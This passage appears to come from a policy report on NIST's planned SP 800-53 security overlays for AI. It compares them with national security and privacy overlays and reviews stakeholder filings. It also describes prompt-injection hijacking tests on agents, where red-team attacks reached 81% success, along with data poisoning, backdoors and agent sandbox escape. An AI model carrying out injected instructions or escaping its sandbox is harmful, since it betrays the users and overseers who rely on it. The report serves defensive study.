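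Input validation shows most clearly how the controls apply differently to a factory and a recruitment system. NIST lists SI-10 and two of its enhancements, including SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can do this because it knows which sensors it owns. A recruitment system has to read documents from strangers, so it can restrict their format but not their source. It could also remove text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white page, but a visible lie about the applicant's experience would still get through.

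Output filtering (SI-15) means checking that a program's output is what the organization expects. The recruitment company could also use it to limit what outsiders learn, for example by telling the agency whether a candidate has passed but not the score. This would make attacks harder but not impossible. Vassilev and colleagues describe forms of membership inference that need only the model's final decision.

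Provenance (SR-04) would require records of where components and data came from. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such records as one defense against targeted poisoning, which they consider very difficult to prevent. The company could record when each résumé arrived, who sent it, and who entered the interview result. If it later found a poisoned résumé, it could look for others from the same source, remove them all and retrain the model. The company couldn't tell from these records whether a résumé was honest.

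Differential privacy (SI-19(06)) is the only one of these four with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that D is the company's training data, D′ is the same data without one applicant, and M is a training process that adds random noise. The process is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. If ε is 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the applicant's data as without it. An attacker who started with even odds that the applicant was in the data could become at most 73% certain. This limit could matter to an applicant whose current employer wants to know who is looking for another job.

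The guarantee covers membership inference and limits the reconstruction of individual records. It doesn't cover model extraction, and Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which differential privacy failed to stop attackers from inferring general properties of the training data. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate, so organizations often choose a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which would allow a factor of about 330 million in the formula above.

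The actual protection may be much stronger than such a figure suggests, because the theory assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the protection, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them. SI-19(06) has no blank for specifying ε, so an organization could adopt the enhancement with a value that guarantees almost no privacy. NIST would need to add advice on choosing and testing the value.

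NIST could also write a new control for screening training data, since none of the 59 is specifically about finding poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that tests each example and leaves it out if adding it makes the model less accurate. The recruitment company could do this before each retraining, but it could miss a carefully made backdoor, which might not lower accuracy.

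## What earlier overlays did

NIST's draft controls for predictive AI consist mostly of optional advice. Some earlier overlays were mandatory for agencies, and their writers added requirements and filled in blanks in the controls. The clearest examples come from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for military, intelligence and other national security systems.

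NIST has made little use of these examples in presenting the AI project. Pillitteri and Vassilev referred their audience to the general guidance in SP 800-53B and to NIST's web page about overlays, but did not name any earlier overlay. The parallels with the national security overlays therefore come from outside NIST.

### The rules for national security systems

CNSS Instruction 1253, *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), is based on a presidential directive. CNSS published overlays as separate attachments to an appendix, so it could add one without reissuing the whole instruction. It issued the Classified Information Overlay this way in 2014 and the Privacy Overlays in 2015.

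CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) is the current edition and uses Revision 5 of the catalogue. It covers all national security systems and takes precedence over NIST's publications where they differ.

CNSS describes overlays as "a form of bulk tailoring agreed to by subject matter experts". Each overlay includes questions for deciding whether it applies to a system. If it does, the agency must use it and can then tailor the resulting controls further. As under NIST's rules, the agency must keep any control that a law or policy requires and justify removing any other. Lack of money or staff is not an acceptable reason for removing a control.

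CNSS also has its own baselines, which are stricter than NIST's. They assume that insider threats exist in the organizations concerned and that skilled, persistent attackers may already be inside their systems. CNSS keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, so each rating brings its own controls. The difference is large for some of the controls that could protect an AI system:

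| Control | NIST security baselines | CNSS security baselines |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10 Information Input Validation | Moderate and high | All integrity levels |
| SI-10(05) Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats | None | High integrity |
| SI-10(06) Injection Prevention | None | All integrity levels |
| SI-15 Information Output Filtering | None | Moderate and high integrity |
| SR-04 Provenance | None | All levels of all three objectives |
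| SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures | None | None |
| SI-19(06) Differential Privacy | None | None |

A military agency that adopted the predictive AI overlay would already have several of the controls that NIST proposes to add. It would still need advice on applying them to a model, because CNSS chose them for national security systems in general.

### How CNSS changed one control

SI-10 requires an organization to check that certain inputs are valid but lets it decide which ones. CNSS extended SI-10 to systems with a low integrity rating, citing advanced persistent threats. It also specified that the checks must cover all inputs to web, application and database servers, and any other input that an attacker could use to run code or overflow a program's memory.

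An agency can no longer meet the requirement by checking only one login form. An assessor can list the system's inputs and ask to see the check for each. By contrast, NIST filled in only one blank across its 11 sample controls for predictive AI.

The CNSS version would help a recruitment system that accepts résumés through a website, since the software would have to reject malformed files. It would not address false claims in a valid file, because setting a value clarifies a control's scope but does not add to what the control can do.

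The change would also close part of the gap for systems that are moderate-impact because of confidentiality alone. Their owners would have to keep SI-10, which NIST's rules may now let them drop. SI-07 and SI-07(01) would still apply only at moderate integrity or higher, so these owners would not have to check the model file for tampering.

Some of CNSS's other values would need rewriting for AI. SI-07(15), Code Authentication, requires a system to verify the source of software before installing it. CNSS applies this to software and firmware whose suppliers provide a cryptographic way to verify them. A free model often comes without a signature, and the person installing it might not think of model weights as software. An AI overlay could name model files and specify how to handle unsigned ones.

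CNSS gives a short reason for each control it adds, such as "Insider Threat" or the number of a directive. It also ticks controls that relate to MITRE ATT&CK, a public collection of attackers' methods based on real incidents, but readers can't see from a tick which attack the control addresses. NIST's attack IDs for AI are more informative, and a full draft could usefully combine them with short reasons like CNSS's.

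### The Classified Information Overlay

The CNSS baselines deliberately omit the special protection that classified information needs, so any national security system that handles such information needs a separate overlay that adds to its baseline.

This overlay has unusually clear conditions for use, because an executive order defines classified information and documents normally carry markings that show their level. A system's owner may disagree with a classification but can't dismiss the overlay as irrelevant just because the project is short of money.

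The 2014 text has a successor. CNSS's 2022 instruction refers to a Classified NSS Overlay, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* lists a "Classified Systems Overlay" under the same instruction. These are probably two names for one document. CNSS keeps some of its overlays on a restricted website, so people outside government can't compare all of them with the AI drafts.

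The rules also apply to companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors that work with classified information, and it based its process for approving their systems on several NIST publications and on Instruction 1253 (DCSA, 2020). The instruction applied to contractors through the government's manual for industrial security. Contractors had to treat the controls as requirements to get approval to run a classified system.

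DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, had an overlay for contractors' standalone systems. According to DCSA, the overlay's minimum baseline was moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. That baseline suits a computer used mainly to store secrets, but it would be a poor starting point for many AI systems.

Suppose a contractor uses such a computer to predict faults in military aircraft, and an employee poisons the model so that it misses a particular fault. No secrets leak, so the confidentiality controls have worked, but the aircraft may be unsafe. The contractor should give the system a higher integrity rating, which would add controls such as SI-07. A rule based only on the classification of the data might not require that higher rating.

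A DCSA diagram of the approval process shows that the contractor applied the Defense Security Service's overlay or CNSS overlays and recorded any controls it had removed. A government reviewer then checked the justification and could send the submission back. The AI overlays have no equivalent reviewer unless an agency or customer provides one.

### The Privacy Overlays

The Privacy Overlays show how an overlay can deal with different levels of sensitivity. There are four, one each for personal information of low, moderate and high sensitivity, and one for health information. According to Bracy, in *Need a Way to Talk to Security?*, federal privacy and security specialists spent three and a half years on them, and all CNSS member agencies had to use them.

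An agency chooses among the first three by rating how much harm exposing the personally identifiable information (PII) could do. The *PII Confidentiality Impact Level Categorization Worksheet* explains that this rating is separate from the system's own confidentiality rating. For example, a database of secret weapon designs might also contain the engineers' office phone numbers. It could need the baseline for high confidentiality but only the Privacy Overlay for low sensitivity.

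NIST could use a second rating for AI in much the same way. A factory's maintenance model and a recruiter's screening model might both be moderate-impact, but the factory's data comes from its own sensors, while strangers write the recruiter's. If the overlay had separate levels for how much outsiders control the inputs, it could require stronger controls for the recruiter without imposing them on the factory. The single list of controls in NIST's outline doesn't make this distinction.

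The Privacy Overlays use a compact notation to show how they change each control:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| + | Select the control |
| -- | Do not select the control |
| E | The overlay extends the control |
| G | The overlay adds guidance |
| V | The overlay sets a value for a parameter |
| R | A law or regulation requires the control, or the control helps to meet one |

The E and G marks show whether an overlay adds a requirement or only explains the existing text. CNSS defines an extension (E) as a statement that adds functions to a control, changes the strength of its mechanism, or adds or limits ways to implement it. NIST's format for the AI overlays also separates changes to a control's wording from changes to its discussion, but it has no special place for legal requirements and no mark for removing a control.

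Controls can move from a baseline to an overlay. NIST puts SI-19 (De-identification) in its privacy baseline, but CNSS removed it from its own in 2022 because it matters only to systems that process personal information. CNSS moved controls of this kind to the Privacy Overlays. A system that predicts pump failures from sensor data alone can leave SI-19 out, while a recruitment system needs a Privacy Overlay.

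An agency under CNSS's rules would therefore normally get SI-19 from a Privacy Overlay, even though NIST's list for predictive AI leaves it out.

The agency's senior privacy official, or someone acting for that official, must approve a system owner's decision that the system contains no personal information. CNSS warns that personal information can turn up in unexpected places, such as user accounts and activity logs. If an agency relies on those logs for accountability or security, it must apply a Privacy Overlay.

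Many AI systems would meet this condition. Suppose an agency's chatbot answers employees' questions about public regulations. The regulations contain nothing personal, but the agency keeps every prompt with the employee's name to investigate misuse. If an employee asks about sick leave and mentions a diagnosis, the log will contain sensitive health information, although nobody designed the chatbot to collect it.

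CNSS's tables flag security controls that may create privacy risks, including SI-04 (System Monitoring), and an agency that selects one must consult its privacy official. If two overlays conflict on whether to apply a control, the security and privacy officials decide together with the system and information owners and the people who manage risk for the whole agency.

The procedure specifies who has to decide how long to keep the chatbot's logs, but it doesn't set the period itself. NIST could adopt a similar procedure for organizations that use several AI overlays. NIST would need a simpler version for small companies, which might not have a separate official for each role.

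The Privacy Overlays also spread beyond national security systems. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, adapted all four for its own systems in *Implementing Privacy Overlays*. Its privacy strategy for fiscal 2020 shows that it still used them and had built them into its wider privacy program. This is an encouraging precedent for voluntary adoption, but the overlays helped Commerce meet duties it already had under federal privacy law. A private company may have no comparable duty for an AI overlay to support.

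### Overlays for a technology or a threat

NIST's overlay for industrial control systems, in SP 800-82, is closer in subject to the AI overlays because it adapts ordinary controls to an unusual technology. For example, it adapts RA-05 (Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning) because a scan that is harmless to an office computer can disrupt the equipment running a factory. NIST advises caution with scans that send traffic to the equipment and suggests alternatives such as scanning a replica.

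Industrial operators can often scan a safer copy of a system with a known method. Scanning an AI model poses a different problem, because the scan can miss what the model has learned. AI users may need a different method altogether, so NIST has more to explain.

The supply chain guidance in SP 800-161 set a precedent for adding controls that the catalogue lacks. Its 2015 edition added a family of provenance controls. NIST gave supply chain risk its own family in the 2020 catalogue, with provenance as SR-04. CNSS included SR-04 in all its security baselines in 2022, and NIST has now proposed it for the predictive AI overlay.

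An AI overlay could follow the same path. NIST might first write a control for finding poisoned training data in an overlay, let organizations try it, and move it into the general catalogue if it proved useful. This could take years, since provenance took five years to get from the supply chain guidance to the catalogue and another two to reach the CNSS baselines.

Other overlays start from a threat or from the importance of a system. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, addresses people who misuse their legitimate access. CNSS's baselines already include some controls against this threat, but CNSS describes them as minimal protection. The federal overlay for high value assets covers systems whose loss or compromise would seriously harm an agency or the country.

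Neither of these overlays is specific to one technology, so both could apply to an AI system. For example, an agency that trains a model to detect tax fraud might need the high value asset overlay because the model is important, and insider controls because its own analysts could alter the training data. It would also want the overlay for predictive AI, so it would have to combine overlays from several organizations.

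The GovRAMP Federal Overlay has a more commercial purpose. GovRAMP assesses the security of cloud services for state and local governments. The overlay aligns GovRAMP's requirements with federal ones, including FedRAMP's, so a cloud company can reuse much of its work when it sells to both levels of government. Companies might adopt an AI overlay for the same reason if several large customers accepted it, even if no law required it.

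### Keeping overlays up to date

An overlay refers to particular controls, so it can become outdated when NIST revises the catalogue. Revision 5, published in September 2020, was a severe test because it added a new family for supply chain risk and merged the privacy controls with the rest. The main overlays fared differently:

| Overlay | Position since Revision 5 |
|---|---|
| Classified information | A successor is in use under CNSS's 2022 instruction |
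| Privacy | CNSS's 2022 instruction still requires the overlays |
| Industrial control systems (SP 800-82) | NIST updated the overlay in 2023 |
| Supply chain (SP 800-161) | NIST updated the guidance in 2022 |
| Insider threat | The 2018 edition refers to the 2014 version of Instruction 1253, which CNSS has replaced |
| GovRAMP Federal Overlay | Uses Revision 5 |

Advice that cites an outdated control can still be right, but somebody has to work out which current control corresponds to the old one, and two organizations might reach different answers.

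Other organizations can submit overlays to NIST's public Security and Privacy Control Overlay Repository (SCOR). NIST's *SCOR Submission Process* requires them to update their overlays within a year of a new revision, or NIST will remove or archive them. NIST doesn't apply this deadline to its own publications, and it took three years to update its industrial overlay.

The repository dates from 2016. NIST's *SCOR Overview* (2016) describes it as a place to share overlays voluntarily and avoid duplicating work. NIST reviews each submission but offers no warranty, and users are responsible for deciding whether an overlay suits them.

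Organizations outside government seem to have made little use of NIST's *Public Overlay Submissions* page. The page is for companies, universities and non-profit groups, and it lists no overlays. Perhaps nobody submitted any, or NIST may have removed some that were out of date.

NIST's *Government-wide Overlay Submissions* includes overlays from government bodies, such as one from US Army Europe for closed networks and another for electronic systems that control entry to buildings. The Army's overlay applies only to a network that has one administrator and one continuous security perimeter, and doesn't connect to any other network. An engineer could check these conditions quickly, but it would be harder to agree on whether an AI office assistant that can read a calendar and suggest meetings is an agent.

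The repository's rule would also be too slow for the new AI overlays. Seven years passed between Revisions 4 and 5 of the catalogue, but NIST released a draft of its next attack taxonomy the year after the 2025 edition. An AI overlay could therefore cite current controls and still omit important attacks. NIST already requires submitted overlays to name events that may trigger an update. It could also name such events for its own AI overlays, including each new edition of the taxonomy.

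### Whether the overlays improved security

The records from Commerce and DCSA show that organizations built overlays into their procedures, but not whether the resulting systems were harder to break into. The purposes Commerce lists for its overlays, such as consistent baselines and earlier attention to privacy, are aims rather than results.

Some evidence suggests that people found the wider process difficult. Sandia National Laboratories' *Selecting RMF Controls for National Security Systems* (2015) tried to clarify how to choose controls after the Defense Department adopted the Risk Management Framework (RMF), and noted that there were many more to choose from than under the previous process. An overlay can reduce this work by making some choices in advance, but its users still need to understand the baseline and resolve any conflicts.

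Isolating the effect of an overlay would be hard even with good records of security incidents. Defense organizations were changing their whole approval process at about the time CNSS published the two overlays. If breaches then became less common, the new process, better software or a change in attackers' targets could explain it. Reported breaches might even rise because better monitoring found attacks that would previously have gone unnoticed.

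A more direct test would compare similar systems before and after they adopted particular controls. For CNSS's version of SI-10, testers could send the same malformed inputs to each system and count how many it accepted. For the Privacy Overlays, they could check whether employees can open personal records they don't need for their jobs. These tests would measure only part of an overlay, but they would be more convincing than a count of completed security plans.

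### What makes AI a harder case

The older overlays covered more settled subjects. The Privacy Act dates from 1974, and the current executive order on classified information from 2009. Some cases under both are still difficult, but their basic categories last much longer than a typical AI product. Factories also keep equipment for many years, so an industrial overlay can remain useful even if NIST takes several years to revise it.

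The overlays that apply to an AI system can change while it is in use. A company might install a chatbot under the generative AI overlay and receive an update six months later that lets the chatbot send emails and edit files. The agent overlay would then apply, but the company might not notice if it chooses overlays only when it buys a system. CNSS tells agencies to reconsider their privacy controls as a system's use changes, and AI users would similarly need to reconsider their overlays at every major update.

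The AI overlays also lack the legal basis that made some of the earlier ones effective. The Privacy Overlays could cite a statute for many of their choices, and CNSS could require its members to apply them. NIST has to persuade most of its readers. Clear reasons for each control would therefore be even more valuable in the AI overlays than in the CNSS overlays, because a company can ignore advice it doesn't understand.

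The Privacy Overlays took long enough to write that NIST's missed deadlines look less unusual. If the AI project also took three and a half years from its concept paper, it would finish in February 2029, well after NIST's target of 2027. NIST's task is easier in that it can publish one volume at a time and doesn't need to reconcile every control with privacy law. But NIST can't expect AI agents to stay much the same while it writes, whereas the Privacy Overlays specialists could expect that of personal information.

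## What stakeholders told NIST

The AI overlays will be voluntary for most organizations, so NIST has good reason to find out what those organizations want before it finishes writing them. It has asked for advice at workshops, by email, on Slack and in a webinar, and CAISI has separately collected views on agent security. The filings to CAISI are public, but NIST has published very little of what people told it about the overlays.

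| Channel | Subject | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, April 2025 | Cyber AI Profile | Blog post and summary report |
| Email and Slack, from August 2025 | Overlay concept paper, later the annotated outline | No comments on the project page |
| Webinar, September 2025 | Overlay project | Slides |
| Workshop, January 2026 | Mainly the Profile, with one track on the overlays | Slides with NIST's questions, blog post and summary report |
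| Working sessions, spring 2026 | Profile, with an update on the overlays | Slides |
| CAISI's request for information, January to March 2026 | Agent security | The filings and a summary report |

### Workshops, email and Slack

The April 2025 workshop took place before the overlay project existed, and participants discussed the concept paper for the Cyber AI Profile instead. NIST held a presentation and panels for in-person and online attendees, followed by three rounds of discussion for those in the room. Security specialists also told NIST that their chiefs were too busy with daily operations to plan for AI and wanted help setting priorities, and that few people had training in both AI and cybersecurity.

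Since August 2025, NIST has taken comments on the overlay concept paper by email and on Slack. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, includes neither the comments nor a summary of them, so it doesn't show how many people responded or whether they liked the plan. Commenters may publish their own letters, but these would show only the views of those who chose to publish.

In the September webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev had such a large audience that they muted everyone and took questions in writing.

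The January 2026 workshop gave people the best chance to discuss the overlays in detail, because they had the annotated outline. One of its four discussion tracks covered the overlays and ran three times, for just over an hour each time. Participants attended three of the four tracks, according to the agenda from NIST (2026), so some may have skipped the overlays. The discussions were open only to people in the room, and NIST banned recording.

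The slides for the day, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), contain 21 questions for the overlay track but not the answers. The questions are good evidence of what NIST was unsure about. Alicia Dawson of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works with NIST, was due to summarize the track at the end of the day.

NIST's blog post *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop* lists ten themes from the discussions, all concerning the Profile. The more than 1,400 comments it mentions are also about the Profile, not the overlays.

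NIST published its formal reports on both workshops on 3 August 2026, 16 months after the first workshop. Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) cover the April workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) cover the January workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, and write in their abstract that NIST gave an update on the overlays.

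NIST said the three online working sessions in spring 2026 were also meant to improve the Profile. On 5 May, NIST reported on its progress with the overlays and then discussed how the Profile should deal with agents.

### The request for information on agents

CAISI issued its request on 8 January 2026, the day NIST released the annotated outline, and closed it on 9 March. In its Federal Register (2026) notice, it asked for concrete examples, case studies and recommendations from people who develop or deploy agents. It received more than 500 responses, which NIST says will inform the agent overlay. Respondents had no draft of that overlay to comment on, so they wrote about agent security in general.

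CAISI published its own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* in May (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. They also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organizations share information, and promote standards.

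In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, review more than 80 of the filings and give more detail about who wanted what. These came from AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as security companies, banks, trade associations, think tanks and universities.

Other filers had broader concerns. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, discussed human control of AI and the resilience of society. It expects the public and companies to adopt agents more readily once these issues are addressed.

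A single filing with a good example can draw NIST's attention to a problem it has overlooked. But filings like these can't show how common an opinion is, because respondents chose whether to comment. A company that sells identity software has more reason to spend a week on a filing than a town that might buy the software. A company can also file its own comment while its trade association files a similar one, so the same interest may count twice. Wallsten and Oh Lam's list contains no hospital or local government. CAISI's listening sessions on healthcare, finance and education may reach some of the people who didn't write in.

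### Existing controls or new ones

Most commonly, the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed said NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents such as SP 800-53 rather than create a separate framework.

NIST cites familiarity as an advantage of building on SP 800-53. This could also save work, because a company using a separate framework might have to document the same agent's account twice and reconcile two sets of findings.

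Some filers consider existing controls inadequate for agents. The Box Commons warns in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) that "a technically secure AI agent can still cause catastrophic harm". The organization wants NIST to treat the safety of an agent's behavior as a separate area of security. It develops credentials related to agent safety and insurance, so it could benefit if NIST agreed.

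Suppose a shop's customer service agent may give refunds of up to $100, and it starts giving one to everybody who complains. Nobody has stolen a password or changed the model. The way the shop has applied AC-06 (Least Privilege) wouldn't stop this, because every refund is within the limit. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic made the related point that, for incident response, federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

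The shop could still use existing controls to limit the damage. The payment system could cap total daily refunds, and SI-04 monitoring could alert a manager when refunds rose sharply. An overlay could recommend both. These measures work for problems that someone anticipated, but Box Commons' objection is harder to answer for unexpected behavior.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Piller (2026), who runs the company Experiential AGI, calls access controls at the edge of a system "structurally insufficient" for agents that work over long periods and pass tasks through several services. A check at login reveals little about what an agent will do three hours later, after it has read 50 web pages. But SP 800-53 also has controls for what happens after login, including AC-03 (Access Enforcement), which an organization can apply to every action. The objection is therefore a better argument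 for adapting the controls carefully than for replacing them.

At the January workshop, NIST asked whether there were AI risks that SP 800-53 doesn't address well. It also asked whether to deal with them in the overlay, in the catalogue itself or in companion documents, and how to keep the catalogue stable while AI changes quickly. NIST hasn't announced any answers.

### The moderate baseline and smaller organizations

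NIST's assumption that organizations already have the moderate baseline in place suits large organizations better than small ones. NIST asked workshop participants whether the baseline captured the risks of AI systems, what it might miss, and what could replace it.

ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned in its filing to CAISI that guidance written for companies with the resources of the largest cloud providers could lock out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other filer who raised this concern directly. ACT was commenting on agent security in general rather than on the moderate baseline, but its concern applies to the baseline too.

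Wallsten and Oh Lam agree that compliance costs small companies more relative to their size. They don't consider this a major problem now, because the companies that filed comments work on many different parts of agent systems and no single one could dictate the rules. They worry more about what happens when NIST chooses between competing designs. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and others have proposed ways to identify agents, and several of them want their own approach to become the foundation. The company whose design NIST adopted would gain a lasting advantage, since its competitors would have to build products to fit that design.

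They don't expect voluntary status to prevent this, because insurers, courts and government buyers may come to rely on a NIST standard. A small developer could then have to follow an overlay to get insurance.

The case for keeping the moderate baseline is that overlays need a starting point, or NIST would have to repeat general security advice in every volume. If NIST assumed only the low baseline, organizations that already had the moderate one would have to read through many controls they didn't need.

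In a footnote to the outline, NIST promised to revisit the assumption after receiving feedback. NIST still listed it at the workshop on 14 January but had dropped it from the corresponding list by 5 May. In the later list, NIST asks for familiarity with SP 800-53 but not for any particular baseline.

The difference could matter to, for example, a software company with 12 employees that knows SP 800-53 well and has adopted the 60 controls that suit its business. If those controls left out any of the moderate baseline, the company would not meet the January assumption, but it could meet the one from May. NIST hasn't explained the omission or said that it has dropped the baseline, so the first full draft could still include it. If NIST has dropped the baseline, it will need to reconsider its plan to list enhancements without their base controls.

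### AI types or architectures

NIST divides the overlays mainly by type of AI, and the filings support a separate one for agents. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, commenters treated agents as different from both ordinary software and chatbots because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with memory, delegated authority and the ability to take many steps quickly. Boston Consulting Group argued that the main security question for an agent is what it may do, whereas for other generative AI it is what the model may produce.

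The same filings also show that agents differ greatly from one another. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants agents to run in virtual machines rather than containers. Both methods separate a program from the rest of a computer, but containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. That risk matters much more for an agent that writes and runs code than for one that can only add appointments to a calendar.

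NIST could instead divide the controls by architecture, meaning how a system is built and what it connects to. One set might cover systems that run code, another systems that read text from strangers, and a third systems that remember earlier sessions. A company would choose the sets that matched its product. This would cover products that are partly chatbot and partly agent, and if a software update gave a product a new capability, the company would add a set of controls without moving the product to a different overlay.

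It would also require customers to know more about the product. A purchasing manager probably knows that the company has bought a chatbot, but might not know whether it keeps a memory or can run code. NIST could keep its volumes and mark each control with the features that make it necessary. An engineer could then filter the controls by feature, and the manager could still find the right volume.

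NIST has faced a similar choice with the Profile. Some commenters asked for a separate section on agents, others for material on agents throughout the document, and others for additions only where agents raise particular problems. In May, NIST presented all three options for discussion. In January, it had asked whether examples of predictive AI could help show where an overlay's scope ends, but it hasn't proposed dividing the overlays by architecture.

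### Detail or durability

Companies and agencies had asked for practical instructions in 2025, and many filers wanted implementation guidance for agents. But participants at the January workshop, who were discussing the Profile, asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that changing technology would soon make them outdated. They also asked for examples and use cases. Several trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told CAISI they wanted voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance.

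Detailed requirements are easier to test. Researchers at Princeton argued in their filing that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could fail about ten times a day at 99.9%, or about once every ten days at 99.999%. An assessor could check such a figure if everyone agreed on what counted as a failure, whereas an instruction to make agents "suitably reliable" would leave the company to judge its own work.

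However, a precise rule can become outdated or stop a company from using something better. If NIST required virtual machines for every coding agent, it would have to revise the overlay when a safer method appeared. It would not have to revise the underlying requirement as soon, which is that code written by an agent must not be able to affect the rest of the computer.

In their filings, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the existing CVE list of software flaws, and Google wanted standard tests for agents. NIST could refer to such resources in an overlay and let others keep them up to date. RA-05 already works similarly. It requires organizations to look for newly reported flaws, but NIST doesn't have to rewrite the control whenever somebody finds one.

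NIST asked workshop participants whether the outline had the right level of detail for policy makers, people who implement controls and assessors. These groups may want different things, since an assessor needs a requirement to check and an engineer might get more from a worked example. NIST also asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay would become overwhelming, and how to decide which ones to include. A list of 59 controls could be harder to use than a shorter one with more detail about each, especially for a small security team.

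### Customers or model providers

When a company uses another company's model, both companies can affect security. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued that an agent needs at least one safeguard that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that commenters rejected relying on the model to refuse harmful instructions, partly because attackers often got past its defenses in tests.

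This puts much of the work on the customer who deploys the agent, which is often reasonable because the customer may be the only one who knows what is at stake. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a person checking it. The model's developer can't know which of a customer's contracts are worth that much, but the customer can require approval for any renewal above $50,000. The customer also decides what the agent can access. FDD, a national security think tank, warned in its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents with bad instructions can do far more damage if they have access to email or bank accounts.

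The filers stand to benefit from what they argue for. The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum would have less to do if customers had to provide more of the safeguards, and CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security products that customers could use to provide them. The filers' argument may still be right, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if some of them stood to lose by it.

Customers can do little about flaws inside a provider's product. CAISI has reported vulnerabilities to three leading American AI companies, which then fixed them. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding a series of flaws that could have let an attacker take over ChatGPT's agent mode. A customer might have reduced the damage by restricting the agent's access, but only OpenAI could fix them.

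Customers also depend on providers for information. At NIST's earlier working sessions on the Profile, participants asked for more openness about suppliers and wanted to know how outside tools had been trained. In its filing to CAISI, the audience measurement company Nielsen proposed "Data Nutrition Labels" that would describe the data behind an AI system. Without something like this, a company that buys a model can do little to check it for poisoned data, even if an overlay clearly calls for this.

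A workable division might give each task to the party that can do it. The provider would fix flaws in the model and tell customers what they need to know, while the customer would limit the agent's permissions and decide when a person must approve its actions. NIST could put the provider's tasks in its planned overlay for AI developers. But it hasn't said how it will divide the controls, and after the January workshop it reported that questions about accountability were still open.

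### What NIST changed

NIST credits feedback for its decision to start the project, both in Pillitteri's post and in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the bulletin that announced the concept paper. It is less clear why NIST made its later changes:

| Change | First appeared | NIST's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use SP 800-53 for the new guidelines | 2025 | Feedback from stakeholders |
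| Write several overlays instead of one for all AI | 2025 | Its own view that users need shorter, separate documents |
| Publish the predictive AI overlay first | January 2026 | None |
| Cut the predictive AI scenarios from four to two | January 2026 | None |
| Put single agents and multi-agent systems in one volume | January 2026 | None |
| Leave the moderate baseline off the list of assumptions | May 2026 | None, though NIST had promised to revisit it after feedback |

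The three changes were already in the outline that NIST published on January 8. The workshop took place six days later, and CAISI had only just issued its request, so neither can have caused them. At the workshop, NIST asked about the cut from four scenarios to two, which it had already made. Comments by email, on Slack or during the webinar could have influenced all three changes. NIST may equally have made them for its own convenience, since two scenarios are quicker to write than four.

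The timing of the May change suggests feedback as the cause more than the alternative, because NIST had spent the winter asking about the moderate baseline. But without the comments or an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether participants objected to the baseline or NIST changed its mind for another reason.

NIST had also retitled the volumes by May. "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive AI" became "Controls for Securing Predictive AI Systems", and the titles for generative AI and agents changed in the same way. The new titles no longer show that these volumes are for organizations that use AI, so a developer could easily choose the wrong volume unless NIST makes clear in the drafts who each one is for.

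## What attack tests and theory say about the limits of listed controls

NIST has yet to publish a complete AI overlay, and nobody appears to have published a trial of one. The evidence on whether listed controls would work is therefore indirect. Researchers have attacked AI systems and counted how often the attacks succeeded, and some have compared defenses that resemble SP 800-53 controls. Nearly all of this work concerns prompt injection against generative models and agents, so it is little help in judging the predictive overlay, the only one with sample controls.

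### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

NIST published its own experiments in January 2025 in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, an agent working on an ordinary request comes across text containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

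The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models that best resisted such attacks at the time. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

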